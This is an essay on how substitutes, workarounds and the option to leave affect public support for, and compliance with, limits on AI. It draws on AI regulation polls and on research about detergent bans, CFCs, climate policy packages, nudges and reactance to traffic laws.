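# How available alternatives affect public acceptance of limits on AI

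## What an outside option is and what it means to accept a rule

Public acceptance of limits on artificial intelligence (AI) covers whether people favour rules that restrict the building or use of AI, whether they think the rule-maker has the right to impose them, and whether they obey. These rules range from caps on the computer chips available for training AI systems to bans on chatbots for children. Studies of older restrictions suggest that people judge a rule partly by what they can do instead. They may find a lawful replacement, get round the rule, or leave the place or company that imposes it. Very few researchers have tested whether this holds for AI, so most of the evidence comes from other fields.

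### What pollsters ask

Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters they want limits on AI. *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI* reports a poll of 1,000 Americans that the Institute for Family Studies ran with YouGov in May 2026. In it, 82% of voters supported a White House proposal to vet AI systems for safety, 4% opposed it and 14% were neutral. A month later the AI Policy Institute, a Washington research group, polled 1,007 likely voters, and 68% favoured a formal review of the most advanced models before wide release.

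The Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, a reprint from USA Today, presents the 68% as the share who "would support" such a review. In the questionnaire, the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), it is the share who preferred review to the only other choice, "light-touch oversight", under which companies mostly test their own models and the government steps in after something goes wrong. When the pollsters simply asked whether people supported or opposed a formal safety review, 65% supported it and 19% opposed it. The two support figures differ by less than the poll's 4.2-point margin of error, so the newspaper's mistake changes little.

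What respondents knew when they answered matters more. They read that a review could create red tape, slow innovation and give officials too much control over which AI products reach the public. Those drawbacks would affect companies, the country, or nobody in particular. They did not read that a tool they use might arrive a year late or disappear, or what they could use in the meantime. The Institute for Family Studies' account also mentions no drawbacks or substitutes.

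Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, did ask about trade-offs. According to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026), it surveyed 2,036 people in late January and early February 2026, who rated twenty principles for a good future with AI, first on their own and then with a trade-off added. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that support barely moved when the trade-off was slower innovation or legal liability for companies, with about 86% still calling verification important and 87% accountability. Support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% when it required the United States to give up control. Gallup found 80% in favour of keeping rules on AI safety and data security even if AI then develops more slowly, though it did not ask which rules. None of these questions asked respondents to give up something in their own daily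 lives.

Poll answers can depend heavily on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute twice offered the same 1,007 people a ban on new data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, in their community. When the alternative was unregulated data centres, 57% chose the ban, but 38% did when the alternative was data centres with safety rules for the AI inside them. The ban was worded identically both times, according to the institute's summary, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Support for a ban on building AI more powerful than today's fell further, from 63% when the alternative was no regulation to 21% when it was mandatory safeguards. The forced choice itself produces some of this shift, because a middle option attracts people who had picked the ban as the lesser evil. The alternatives in this poll are other policies a government might adopt, and they don't specify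 what a person could do once a rule is in force.

### Three kinds of outside option

An outside option is the best thing a person can do instead of accepting what a rule leaves them. If a landlord bans dogs from a block of flats, a tenant who owns a terrier accepts what the rule leaves her by living there without a dog.

She might get a cat, which the landlord allows. A cat is a *permitted substitute*, a lawful alternative that gives some or all of the benefit the rule removes. How much it gives depends on what she wants from a pet. If she wants company in the evenings, she may hardly notice the difference, but a cat won't give her a reason to go running.

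She might keep the terrier and take it out by the back stairs after dark. This is a *workaround*, a way of keeping the restricted thing despite the rule. A workaround can be legal. If the landlord exempts assistance animals and she registers the terrier as one on weak evidence, she is still going against the purpose of the ban.

Or she might move to a building that takes dogs. That is *exit*: leaving the provider, employer or country that makes the rule.

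Her outside option is whichever of these is best for her, after she counts the trouble and the risk. Tenants under the same ban can have different outside options, since a richer neighbour can move more easily and a neighbour on the ground floor can hide a dog more easily. Her outside option also depends on what she believes, so a dog-friendly building she has never heard of cannot affect how she feels about her landlord.

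### Supporting, respecting, obeying and protesting

"Accepting" a rule can mean at least four things. *Policy support* is saying one favours the rule. *Perceived legitimacy* is the belief that whoever makes the rule has the right to make it and that people should obey. *Compliance* is doing what the rule asks, whatever one thinks of it. *Absence of protest* is not openly opposing the rule, for example through a complaint, a petition or a vote against the people responsible.

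In the block of flats, a tenant can accept the ban in one sense and reject it in another. The terrier's owner thinks the ban is unfair but complies by giving the dog to her sister, because she cannot afford to move. The man upstairs has complained about barking for years and publicly supports the ban, yet he breaks it by keeping his own elderly spaniel, which never barks. A third tenant has no pet and would enjoy the quiet, but she signs a petition against the ban because she thinks the landlord had no right to impose it halfway through everyone's lease.

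Alternatives can push these responses in opposite directions. Suppose a dog-friendly building opens across the road. The angriest dog owners move there, the petition loses half its signatures, and nearly everyone who stays obeys the ban. Protest has fallen and compliance has risen, though no one has come to like the rule. A landlord who judged the ban by the number of complaints would wrongly think he had won people over. The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and protesting "voice".

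American polls show a similar gap between support for AI rules and trust in those who would write them. In an October 2026 survey of 2,980 people, 76% said the government does too little to regulate AI (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, 2026). Yet in February, 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate it effectively (Pew Research Center, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Doubting that an agency is competent is different from denying its right to act, so Pew's figure is only a rough guide to legitimacy. A May 2025 poll by FIRE (2025), a free-speech advocacy group, comes a little closer to measuring legitimacy. It found that 69% were at least moderately concerned that the government might use AI rules to silence criticism of elected officials. People with that fear may still tell pollsters they want AI rules,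 but polls on support can't show whether they would obey them.

### Where the idea comes from

The social psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley worked out the idea for personal relationships in *The Social Psychology of Groups* (1959). They held that people judge a relationship by two standards. The comparison level is roughly what a person has come to expect from relationships of that kind, and it determines how satisfied they are. The comparison level for alternatives is the value of the best alternative available to them, and it determines whether they stay. AURA Lab's *Social Exchange Theory*, a university teaching page, gives the example of a worker who stays in a draining job because she has no other offer.

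Rusbult (1980), in *Commitment and Satisfaction in Romantic Associations*, turned the two standards into simple sums and tested them:

- satisfaction = value of the relationship − comparison level
- commitment = value of the relationship + what one has invested in it − value of the best alternative

In her first study, 171 students read a story about a student whose partner has moved away and who then meets someone new. Rusbult varied how attractive the newcomer was, how far away the partner lived, and how much the character had invested in the relationship. The students imagined themselves as the character and rated their commitment on three nine-point questions, for a combined score from 3 to 27. In all six pairings of distance and investment, an attractive newcomer lowered commitment, by 1.5 to 3.9 points. A survey of people in real relationships had similar results. Rusbult also noted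 that heavy investment and poor alternatives can trap people in an unhappy relationship, which is roughly the position of the terrier's owner.

In the economics of bargaining, an "outside option" is what a negotiator gets by walking away. In the standard model, where two sides take turns making offers, the outside option affects the deal only if it is better than what the negotiator would get by continuing to bargain. For example, being able to move to a worse flat at the same rent gives a tenant no leverage over her landlord.

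Neither theory applies neatly to public rules. Students' imagined romances are very different from legislation, and one citizen cannot hold out for a better law, though many voters together can. The theories also imply a tension, because a better alternative weakens a person's tie to whoever makes the rule but also makes the rule easier to live with. If the terrier's owner would be nearly as happy with a cat, she loses little under the ban and may not mind it. If a nicer flat is available across the road, she again loses little, but she now has less reason to put up with anything else the landlord does. It therefore makes sense to distinguish substitutes from exit, even where both reduce the same loss.

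### Who bears a limit on AI

A *compute limit* restricts the chips, data centres or training runs (the long computations that produce a model) used to build AI. It affects chip makers, cloud companies and AI developers first, and ordinary users later, through higher prices or slower progress. In June 2026, voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban on data centres. Chatbot users there lose nothing as long as companies build data centres elsewhere. This may partly explain why frequent AI users object to local data centres almost as often as people who never use AI (60% against 64% in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

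A *model-access limit* restricts who may use a given AI model. The pre-release reviews in the polls above impose this limit temporarily, because only the developer can use a model until it passes. Export controls on AI software also limit access, and most of the people they exclude live abroad and are not surveyed in American polls. Someone who cannot use one model may be able to use a competitor's model or an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run.

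A *deployment limit* restricts offering or using an AI product for a given purpose or group. It can burden people who already rely on the product. Pew found that 20% of American adults use chatbots for medical advice, 10% for emotional support and 4% for companionship. If a law ended one of those uses, the people affected would know what they had lost, and most would probably look for an alternative quickly.

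### The hypothesis and what would count against it

The hypothesis is that changing only people's alternatives, while the rule, its purpose and its author stay the same, will change acceptance in a direction that depends on the kind of alternative and on which of the four responses is measured. A good permitted substitute should raise support. An easy workaround should lower compliance, but its effect on support is harder to predict. Exit should reduce protest, if only because some people who would have protested leave.

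*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a kind of experiment that could test the hypothesis. It showed respondents two hypothetical regulations side by side, had them choose one, and had them rate their support for each. The regulations differed in purpose (people's safety or technological innovation), author (government authorities or technology firms) and level (national or international). None of these features describes what respondents would lose or could use instead. If researchers used rules that required respondents to give something up, varied the available alternatives as well, and found no change in either the choices or the ratings, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis, at least for policy support.

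Some existing figures are mild evidence against the idea that personal loss matters a great deal. If it did, people who use AI often should support regulation much less than people who never use it, but they support it only slightly less. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin found that 73% of daily users thought the government did too little, against 76% of non-users. The highest share, 84%, was among people who use AI less than once a month. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the share wanting more regulation at 62% of frequent users and 66% of everyone. The Annenberg gap was wider, 63% of heavy users against 71% of non-users, but the sample had only 253 non-users, so the gap could be due to chance.

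It is debatable how much weight these gaps deserve. "More regulation" does not specify a rule or any restriction on chatbots, so respondents had no loss to react to. Frequent use is also a poor measure of having a bad outside option, since a daily user may have four other chatbots to choose from. The evidence on age is mixed. Younger adults use chatbots more, and Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reported that 66% of voters under 30 put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, against 88% of those 65 and over, which fits the hypothesis. In the Annenberg survey, though, adults under 30 were the age group most likely to say that the government had done too little.

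Another possibility is that people judge AI rules as citizens and give little thought to their own convenience. Fathom's steady 86% and 87% are consistent with that. Alternatives could still matter to such people, because they may see a rule that anyone can get around as pointless and oppose it even if they lose nothing by it. An experiment that only made a workaround easier could not distinguish this objection from concern for one's own convenience. To separate the two, researchers would have to vary the respondent's own alternatives while holding fixed how well the rule works on everyone else.

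## Permitted substitutes and milder policies

### How a substitute changes the loss

A person's loss under a rule is the gap between what she had and the best legal alternative. Suppose a state bars people under 18 from companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner. A fifteen-year-old who used one to practise Spanish can switch to a language app and lose little. A classmate who talked to one every night about his parents' divorce loses much more if his best alternative is a school counsellor with a three-week waiting list.

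A smaller loss should make a rule seem less intrusive, meaning less disruptive to how people live. It may also make the rule seem fairer. A ban takes most from the people who relied most on the banned thing, and a good substitute helps those same people most, so their losses end up closer to everyone else's. This fits a 2017 survey of 2,034 Swiss citizens about policies to cut car emissions, in which respondents were more likely to back a measure if they had rated it as effective, fair and unintrusive. That is only a correlation, though, and someone who dislikes a road toll for other reasons may well call it unfair.

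A substitute can also be so similar to the banned product that it defeats the purpose of the ban. If teenagers barred from companion chatbots ask a general-purpose chatbot to play the same friend, they lose nothing, but the ban does not help the parents who wanted it. A substitute should therefore raise support most when it keeps the benefit of the banned product without the harm.

### Detergent in Miami

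In the early 1970s the county around Miami banned laundry detergents containing phosphates, which feed algae in lakes and rivers. Tampa had no such ban. Mazis, Settle and Leslie (1973) compared women in the two cities, and Mazis (1975) studied the ban further. Women in Miami thought more highly of phosphate detergents than women in Tampa did. Mazis attributed this to reactance, the urge to regain a threatened freedom, which makes the forbidden thing more attractive.

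A comparison within Miami bears more directly on substitutes. Some manufacturers sold a phosphate-free version under the same brand name, so their customers could keep buying their usual brand. Women who had to switch brands reacted more strongly, although both groups had lost phosphates and could still buy detergent. The groups differed in how close the replacement seemed to what they had used before.

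The researchers could not assign women to cities or brands, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Another, simpler explanation for the gap between the cities is that some Miami women may have rated phosphates highly because their washing had got worse. Phosphates help detergent clean in hard water, and Miami women had more reason to try both kinds of detergent. Worse washing would still be a drawback of the ban, but the ratings would then reflect disappointment with a poor substitute and have little to do with reactance.

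*Phosphates and the Environmental Free Lunch*, which the economist W. Kip Viscusi wrote after Wisconsin had reimposed a phosphate ban, argues that lawmakers overlooked the costs of such bans. The bans seem to cost nothing because no factory closes, taxpayers pay nothing, and shoppers can still buy phosphate-free detergent. But a substitute can be on sale and still work poorly. Similarly, a legislator who restricts one chatbot can truthfully say that others remain available without knowing whether they do the job that people used the first one for.

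### Replacing CFCs

People often cite the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty limiting chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as proof that substitutes make restrictions acceptable. The main chemicals were CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons), used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and spray cans. The usual account is that governments could agree to give up CFCs because industry had replacements ready.

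Pumps, roll-ons and other propellants were already on sale when the United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. But the main replacement refrigerant was not yet on sale when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had cut back its research on replacements around 1980, when further regulation looked unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there was a market for them, and the treaty helped to create that market.

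The expectation of substitutes may still have mattered a great deal. The 1987 Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to halve their CFC use over about a decade, which gave companies time to develop replacements. In 1990, governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely. By then producers had made progress on replacements, but scientists had also found stronger evidence that CFCs were destroying ozone, so it is hard to say how much substitutes contributed to the decision.

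China and India did not join the Montreal Protocol, the treaty limiting ozone-depleting chemicals, until after richer countries agreed in 1990 to create a fund that would help poorer ones pay for substitutes. Affordable substitutes seem to have influenced their decision, although the treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

All this concerns governments and companies. Most households had little to accept when CFCs were phased out, because a fridge with a new refrigerant keeps food just as cold. Owners of older cars noticed more, because converting an air conditioner to the new refrigerant cost money, and a black market in CFCs developed in the United States in the mid-1990s. A replacement can work well for new buyers but poorly for people who already depend on the old product. This is likely to matter for AI products that people already use.

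### Packages of rules and alternatives

Governments can also supply the substitute themselves. When Switzerland introduced a distance-based charge on heavy lorries, it put money into new rail links across the Alps and passed some of the revenue to its cantons. *Can policy-packaging increase public support for costly policies?* (Wicki, Huber and Bernauer, 2020) cites research that found this use of the revenue crucial to making the charge politically feasible. Political scientists call this policy packaging, which means combining an unpopular measure with others that people like or that soften its effects.

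*The effects of policy design complexity on public support for climate policy* (Fesenfeld, 2022) reports the largest experiment on packages covered here, with 9,115 respondents in Germany and the United States. Respondents compared pairs of randomly assembled proposals to reduce either meat eating or the use of fossil-fuel cars, picked one from each pair, and rated both. At first, each proposal contained a single measure. About a third of the respondents, chosen at random, then compared packages built from four measures, each of which could be absent, moderate or strong. The measures were a tax on meat or fuel, restrictions on consumers (such as meat-free days in public cafeterias or car-free days in city centres), emission standards for producers, and government support for low-emission products. Government support is the closest of these to a permitted substitute, because it makes it easier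 to buy something other than meat or a petrol car.

The table shows how much some of these measures changed the chance that a respondent would choose a package, in percentage points.

| Measure in the package | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| High tax on meat or fossil fuel | −8.9 | −18.2 |
| Government support for low-emission products | +14.1 | +7.8 |
| Strict emission standards for producers | +9.4 | +4.5 |

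If the effects are additive, support for alternatives more than offsets a high tax in Germany, for a net gain of 5.2 points. In the United States it offsets less than half of the tax's effect, and adding producer standards still leaves a net loss of 5.9 points. Most of the difference between the countries comes from Americans' stronger dislike of the tax.

Fesenfeld also estimated that Germans would choose a package containing a high fossil-fuel tax 30% of the time if it had no compensating measures. They would choose it 59% of the time if the tax were combined with strong support for low-emission transport, much stricter standards for car makers and no limits on driving into city centres. The 59% does not measure approval, because respondents had to pick one of two proposals, and an average package would win half the time even if people disliked both.

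A more basic problem with treating these results as evidence about substitutes is that people may like subsidies even when no rule has taken anything from them. If so, a subsidy would make any package more popular without reducing the loss a restriction causes. A study could test this by checking whether subsidizing alternatives raises support more for a package with a harsh restriction than for one without. If the increase is the same for both, the subsidy is popular in its own right.

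Wicki and colleagues showed 2,034 Swiss citizens pairs of policy packages for cutting car emissions or promoting electric cars. The main measures were stricter energy labels, a ban on registering high-emission cars, road pricing and an emissions-based car tax. Some packages also included an information campaign, a trial period with an evaluation, or the involvement of experts. Each of these additions made people more likely to choose a package, and packages without any of them were not predicted to win a majority. None of the additions gives drivers another way to get to work, so added measures can raise support without providing a substitute. They might reassure people that the government knows what it is doing or, in the case of the trial, that it can reverse the policy. Wicki and colleagues also expected the additions to increase support for charges and taxes more than for bans and labels,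 but found no significant difference.

The same experiment offers a better clue that personal loss matters. Of the personal characteristics the researchers examined, driving frequency had the strongest effect, with people who drove more days a week rating the packages lower. Unlike the American polls on AI regulation, in which frequent AI users differed little from non-users, the packages named particular measures that would affect drivers.

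A Swedish survey of car owners that Wicki and colleagues review comes closer to testing a real substitute. It paired higher taxes on fossil fuel with either better public transport or subsidies for renewable fuel. On a seven-point scale, the public transport package scored 0.63 points higher than the tax alone, and the renewable fuel package scored 1.32 points higher. Renewable fuel may have helped more because drivers can use it without giving up the car. But the owners liked the alternatives better without the tax, and they focused on the tax when they judged a package. Whether bundling seems to raise support therefore depends on whether the package is compared with the tax alone or the alternative alone.

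Packages can also seem more restrictive than single measures. Fesenfeld's respondents rated on a seven-point scale whether each proposal restricted their lifestyle, and packages scored 0.13 points higher in Germany and 0.16 higher in the United States. He argues that each added measure seems to restrict people's lives a little more. The differences are small, and his packages could include taxes and consumer restrictions as well as subsidies, so some did restrict people more. The experiment therefore doesn't show that adding a good substitute makes a ban feel more intrusive.

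The study shows that people pay particular attention to the costly parts of a complicated proposal. On its own, a high tax cut the chance of choosing a proposal by 15.0 points in Germany and 27.2 in the United States. Inside a package, these effects shrank to 8.9 and 18.2 points, but the attractive measures lost even more of their influence. If a government combines a restriction with many benefits, voters may notice the restriction and overlook many of the benefits.

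Public acceptance also depends on who gets the alternative. Wicki and colleagues mention research on an Indian scheme under which cars with odd and even number plates drive on alternate days. Exempting some drivers did not raise support, and those without an exemption felt unfairly treated. A limit on AI models that exempted large companies or licensed researchers could provoke the same complaint from everyone else.

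### When a milder policy is on offer

People can use a permitted substitute, such as a language app or a rail link, once a rule is in force. A milder policy gives them something to support instead of the rule. For example, a legislature considering a ban on companion chatbots for children might also consider requiring the chatbots to remind children to take breaks. Parents worried about the ban could then back the reminders and still feel they had done something about the problem.

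Researchers tested this idea with climate policy in six survey experiments published in 2019. They asked people recruited online to imagine themselves as policymakers deciding on a carbon tax of $40 a ton. One group could pass the tax or do nothing. The other group could also pass a green nudge, a small change that steers people without forcing them. In this case, households would get renewable electricity unless they opted out. Although the second group could pass both policies, 55% of them passed the tax, with or without the nudge, compared with 70% of the first group.

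| Experiment | Support for the tax, no nudge available | Support for the tax, nudge available |
|---|---|---|
| First test (201 people) | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat of the first test | 72% | 63% |
| Repeat, with the tax's costs spelled out | 46% | 38% |
| Costs spelled out, green nudge (second run) | 45% | 26% |
| Costs spelled out, pension nudge | 44% | 44% |

The 8-point falls in the repeat could each be due to chance. The second run with a green nudge gave stronger evidence. It also ruled out the explanation that people dislike passing two policies at once, because support for the carbon tax fell only when the nudge addressed the same problem, and did not change when the nudge was to save for a pension.

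The effect also appeared when the researchers changed only the order of the questions. Support for the tax was 61% when people decided on it first and 43% when they decided on the nudge first. Asking about a pension nudge first likewise cut support for a larger social security programme from 59% to 41%. The effect appeared even among 641 graduates of a public policy school, many of whom had worked on policy. Their support for the carbon tax was 76% when the tax came first and 59% when the nudge did.

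The researchers thought nudges give people false hope of solving a problem without paying much. In the first test, people rated the nudge as about as effective as the tax, although the tax would cut emissions far more. The final experiment supported this explanation. Telling people how little the nudge would achieve raised support for the tax from 60% to 72%. Telling them that the government could use the revenue to lower other taxes raised it to 73%. Neither message made the nudge significantly less popular.

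In the AI Policy Institute's poll, safety rules similarly drew support away from a local ban on data centres. The poll made people choose between the two, so it is weaker evidence than the carbon experiments, in which people could have both policies and many still dropped the stricter one.

Whether that is a mistake depends on how well the milder policy works. Replacing a carbon tax with a weak nudge means more emissions, but replacing a ban on data centres with safety rules may be sensible if the rules address people's worries about the data centres. The remedy from the last carbon experiment may also be harder to use for AI. Researchers could tell people that the nudge would do little because they had estimates of its effect. For a new product, a government may not have similar estimates of how much harm break reminders would prevent compared with a ban.

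### A stricter policy as the alternative

Even if a mild policy makes a strict one look unnecessary, the threat of a strict policy may not make a mild one look reasonable. Hagman, Erlandsson and colleagues (2019) expected that it would, but found otherwise in *The effect of paternalistic alternatives on attitudes toward default nudges*.

In one study, Swedish adults read about four nudges. Unless a person opted out, Sweden would register them as an organ donor, add a climate fee to their air fares, raise their pension contributions with each pay rise, and call them for cancer screening at 40. One group read only about the nudges. Another also read that the alternative was to do nothing. A third read that the alternative was a law without an opt-out, which would follow if the nudge was not accepted. Under such a law, for example, everyone would have to be an organ donor.

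In the first study, with about 600 people, the threat of a law did not significantly change whether people found the nudges acceptable, but it made them more likely to say that the nudges restricted freedom of choice. The second study analysed responses from 692 people and used finer ratings, with total acceptance running from −12 to 12. Average acceptance was 4.61 when the alternative was doing nothing, 4.50 when the researchers mentioned no alternative, and 3.28 when the alternative was a law. The drop is modest, about a quarter of the typical spread between respondents, but it is the opposite of what was predicted.

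Hagman and colleagues suggest two explanations. People who dislike compulsion may extend their dislike of the law to the nudge presented with it. Alternatively, some people may prefer the law. Someone who thinks organ donation saves lives may reject an opt-out system because rejecting it would bring in a stronger policy. The researchers think this preference may be more likely in Sweden, where people have long trusted the state to act in their interests.

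It is also unclear how many respondents took in the alternative. When asked afterwards what the alternative had been, 72% of those who read about the law answered correctly, but only 36% of those who read that nothing would happen did. The second group may therefore have differed little from the group that read about no alternative. That weakens the comparison between doing nothing and passing a law, though the law also did worse than no stated alternative.

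Even so, Hagman and colleagues cite earlier research on three policies in which a majority preferred the nudge to the law each time they compared the two directly. But a person can prefer an opt-out to compulsion and still not find the opt-out acceptable. Similarly, in the carbon experiments, about 86% of people supported the green nudge whether they considered it before the tax, after it or alongside it. In these studies, a mild policy could reduce support for a strict one, but the strict policy did not increase support for the mild one. Proposing a ban on a whole class of AI models may therefore not build support for a licensing scheme by making it look moderate.

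### Choosing between prices and bans

In the carbon experiments, people could always choose to do nothing. Andor, Eßer and colleagues removed that option in *Prices or bans?* (2026). In autumn 2024 they asked 4,040 German adults to assume that the government had already made a binding decision to reduce sugar consumption or car traffic in city centres, and to say only how it should do so.

For each goal, participants chose between a charge and a ban at five levels of the charge. For sugary drinks, the charge went from 10 to 50 cents a litre. The milder ban covered advertising and prominent supermarket displays, and the stricter one capped the sugar in each drink. For cars, the charge was a toll of €2 to €10 per trip into the centre. The milder ban kept certain cars out on certain days, based on their number plates, and the stricter one closed most of the centre to cars.

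When the alternative was a charge, the stricter ban often drew more support than the milder one. With a €2 toll as the alternative, 28% chose the number-plate ban and 42% chose the largely car-free centre. With a €10 toll, these shares were 48% and 60%. Respondents also chose the sugar cap over the charge more often than they chose the advertising ban over it. They judged the stricter bans less fair than the milder ones but more effective, which suggests that many of them cared more about effectiveness than fairness. This conflicts with the usual finding, which Andor and colleagues acknowledge, that people prefer softer policies.

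The way the question is asked may be one reason. A person asked only about a ban can reject it and keep using her car in the centre, but if she is asked how to reach a goal that the government will pursue anyway, she may want a policy that at least works. The two stricter bans also leave people with different options. A cap on sugar applies to the manufacturer, and shoppers can still buy a slightly less sweet version of the same drink, so in effect the rule comes with a substitute. A car-free centre takes away much more, and although more people chose it than the toll, fewer chose it than chose the sugar cap.

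More people switched to a ban as the city toll rose, but fewer chose one as the sugar charge rose, with support for the advertising ban falling from 64% to 54%. Andor and colleagues point out that people often regard driving as a necessity and sugary drinks as a choice. Substitutes may be part of the explanation, since anyone can avoid a charge on cola by drinking water, but a commuter with no good bus can't avoid the toll. This is a guess, because the researchers did not vary what people could drink or how else they could travel.

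When some respondents read that the lowest charge could cut traffic or the consumption of sugary drinks by about 20%, the share who always preferred the ban fell by roughly five percentage points in each comparison. In the carbon experiments, learning that the nudge was weak increased support for the tax. In both cases, people moved towards the policy that seemed more likely to work.

Only about 10% of participants chose charges every time or bans every time across all 20 choices, and 79% chose differently for sugar and for cars. People's views of car rules may therefore not predict their views of AI rules. The sample was also older than the German public, with an average age of 61.

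The popularity of the strict bans in the German experiment is little evidence of how such a ban would fare in a vote where people could still refuse any new rule. About 80% of respondents wanted to reduce sugar consumption and about 60% wanted less traffic in city centres, but only around half wanted the government to act on either. About 10% declined to choose between the sugar policies and about 20% between the car policies, and people who rejected the goal were much more likely to decline. A legislature that is debating whether to limit chatbots at all could still refuse any new rule, and a milder bill could draw votes away from a ban. A regulator whom the law already requires to keep children off companion chatbots is closer to the experiment's set-up, and might find that parents prefer a strict rule to one that children can ignore.

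## Rules that seem certain and rules that seem escapable

The Germans who chose strict bans on sugar and city traffic had first read that the government would act regardless of their opinion. They might have answered differently if they had believed they could stop the government. Psychologists have two theories that predict opposite responses when a rule takes something away. People's response may depend on whether they think they can still escape the rule.

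### Why the same rule could anger people or win them over

The psychologist Jack Brehm set out the theory of reactance in 1966. In an early experiment, he and three colleagues let people choose a record as a gift. People who learned that they could not have a particular record rated it as much more desirable. The theory implies that a teenager banned by law from using companion chatbots would want one more than before and resent the law.

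Rationalization has the opposite effect, leading people to see an unavoidable situation as better than they otherwise would. The idea draws partly on research into cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs and actions clash, which they often reduce by adjusting their preferences to fit what they have already done. It also draws on system justification theory, which holds that people want to see their society as legitimate and so look for reasons to approve of it. On this account, the teenager would decide that companion chatbots were rather dull anyway and that the law is sensible.

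Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that each account is right under different conditions. Most research on rationalization had studied events that had already happened or definitely would, while people in reactance research usually had a way out. For example, someone who cannot have a record as a gift can still buy it in a shop. The shop is an outside option, though the paper does not use that term.

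Laurin and her colleagues called a restriction "absolute" if it is complete, certain and permanent. A ban on driving by older people would be nonabsolute if it exempted some of them, needed further approval, was hard to enforce, or might soon be repealed. They expected people to rationalize absolute restrictions and react against nonabsolute ones. Laurin explained in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With* that people are better off giving up when they can do nothing about a rule, but that if they have a chance of beating it, wanting the forbidden thing more will motivate them to fight.

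### Speed limits and phones at the wheel

Laurin and her co-authors first tested this on 76 undergraduates, who all read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. A control group read nothing else. Another group read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. The rest read that it would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. The students then rated how much they supported lower limits and how much the limits would annoy them, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

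Students who thought the law was certain viewed lower limits more favourably than the control group did (β = 0.26, p = .04). Students who thought it might fail viewed them less favourably (β = −0.18, p = .06). β is the effect size in standardized units, and p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the wording had no effect. The effects were stronger among frequent drivers, at 0.41 for the certain law and −0.40 for the uncertain one. Students who rarely drove showed neither response.

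That pattern makes sense if both responses are ways of coping with a personal loss. It also suggests that many limits on AI will provoke neither response. Someone who never uses a companion chatbot has no freedom to defend or disappointment to explain away. But the experiment had only about 25 students in each group, and reliably estimating how the effect varied with driving takes more people.

The students may also have been reasoning about what the wording implied. A law that is certain to pass sounds as if nobody objects to it, while mentioning a vote reminds readers that some officials might. To address this, the researchers ran a larger experiment with 258 American adults, this time about a ban on using a phone while driving. Participants read that the ban was certain, very likely or somewhat likely to take effect, or read only about the dangers of phones. Half read about the United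 States and half about India. An Indian ban would carry the same hints about whether such a law was a good idea, but it would not restrict the participants' own driving in the United States.

This time the researchers measured how much people valued using a phone while driving, by asking how important it was to them and how much they would mind being unable to. Participants who read about the United States valued phone use less than those who read about India when the ban was certain, but more when it was only likely. With no ban, the country made no difference. A very likely ban and a somewhat likely one had similar effects, so in this experiment even a small chance of defeating the rule produced reactance.

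The comparison with India is not fully conclusive, because Americans may learn more about what is reasonable on American roads from their own government than from India's.

Some of the p-values also appear to be too low. Laurin and her co-authors reported that the certain ban differed from the American control group at p = .02, the very likely ban at .04 and the somewhat likely ban at .001. They calculated these values with three degrees of freedom, which is right for comparing four groups, but each comparison involved only two. If the test statistics are otherwise standard, the p-values should be about .06, .10 and .02. Those for the comparisons between the United States and India would still be below the usual .05 threshold.

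### From certainty to alternatives

Both experiments varied only the chance that a rule would pass. Participants were not told that police rarely stop drivers for using phones, or that hands-free calls would stay legal. Laurin and colleagues count a rule that is hard to enforce as nonabsolute, but they did not test one. Applying their result to outside options therefore requires a further inference, which differs for workarounds and substitutes.

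A workaround makes a rule incomplete, so by their definition it should provoke reactance. But Laurin's reasoning concerns people who must fight for what they want, and someone with an easy workaround doesn't have to. *Rebels for a Reason* (Schumpe and Leander, 2025) describes a later theory of Brehm's that addresses this conflict. In that theory, motivation rises with difficulty until the goal becomes impossible, so reactance should be weakest when regaining a freedom is either very easy or impossible.

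Suppose a companion app asks users to tick a box saying they are 18. A fourteen-year-old ticks it and hardly thinks about the law. If the app instead checks faces and documents so well that no child gets in, she may lose interest. The law might bother her most if she could get in by borrowing her brother's passport when he is out. The phone experiment could not detect this pattern because both of its uncertain bans were likely to pass and neither was easy to evade.

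A permitted substitute doesn't make a rule less certain, and it should reduce reactance. As Schumpe and Leander note, Brehm's original theory held that people react more strongly to losing a freedom when nothing else can meet the same need. They therefore argue that anyone introducing a restriction should first offer other ways to reach the same goal.

Their evidence for this advice comes from research on persuasion. In a 2015 experiment by Shen, people who read a threatening message about skin cancer felt less reactance if it offered two ways to protect themselves, sunscreen and clothing, than if it offered only one. But both were ways to comply with the message, and neither replaced the pleasure of lying in the sun. In another experiment, environmental activists watched a video of a violent protest group. Those who also saw a video of peaceful activism liked the violent group less and were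 less inclined to join it. Peaceful activism was a real substitute for violent protest, but the experiment involved no ban, and the researchers did not measure reactance.

By this reasoning, people should resist a rule most when it is uncertain and leaves them without a substitute, and least when it is certain and they have a good substitute. Researchers have not tested the effects of certainty and substitutes together.

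Laurin's account also does not fit easily with the popularity of trial periods in the Swiss experiment on car policies. It implies that a trial should provoke reactance because it is temporary. Perhaps a trial reassures people who are comparing proposals, as the Swiss respondents were, while people already living under one would see a chance to end it.

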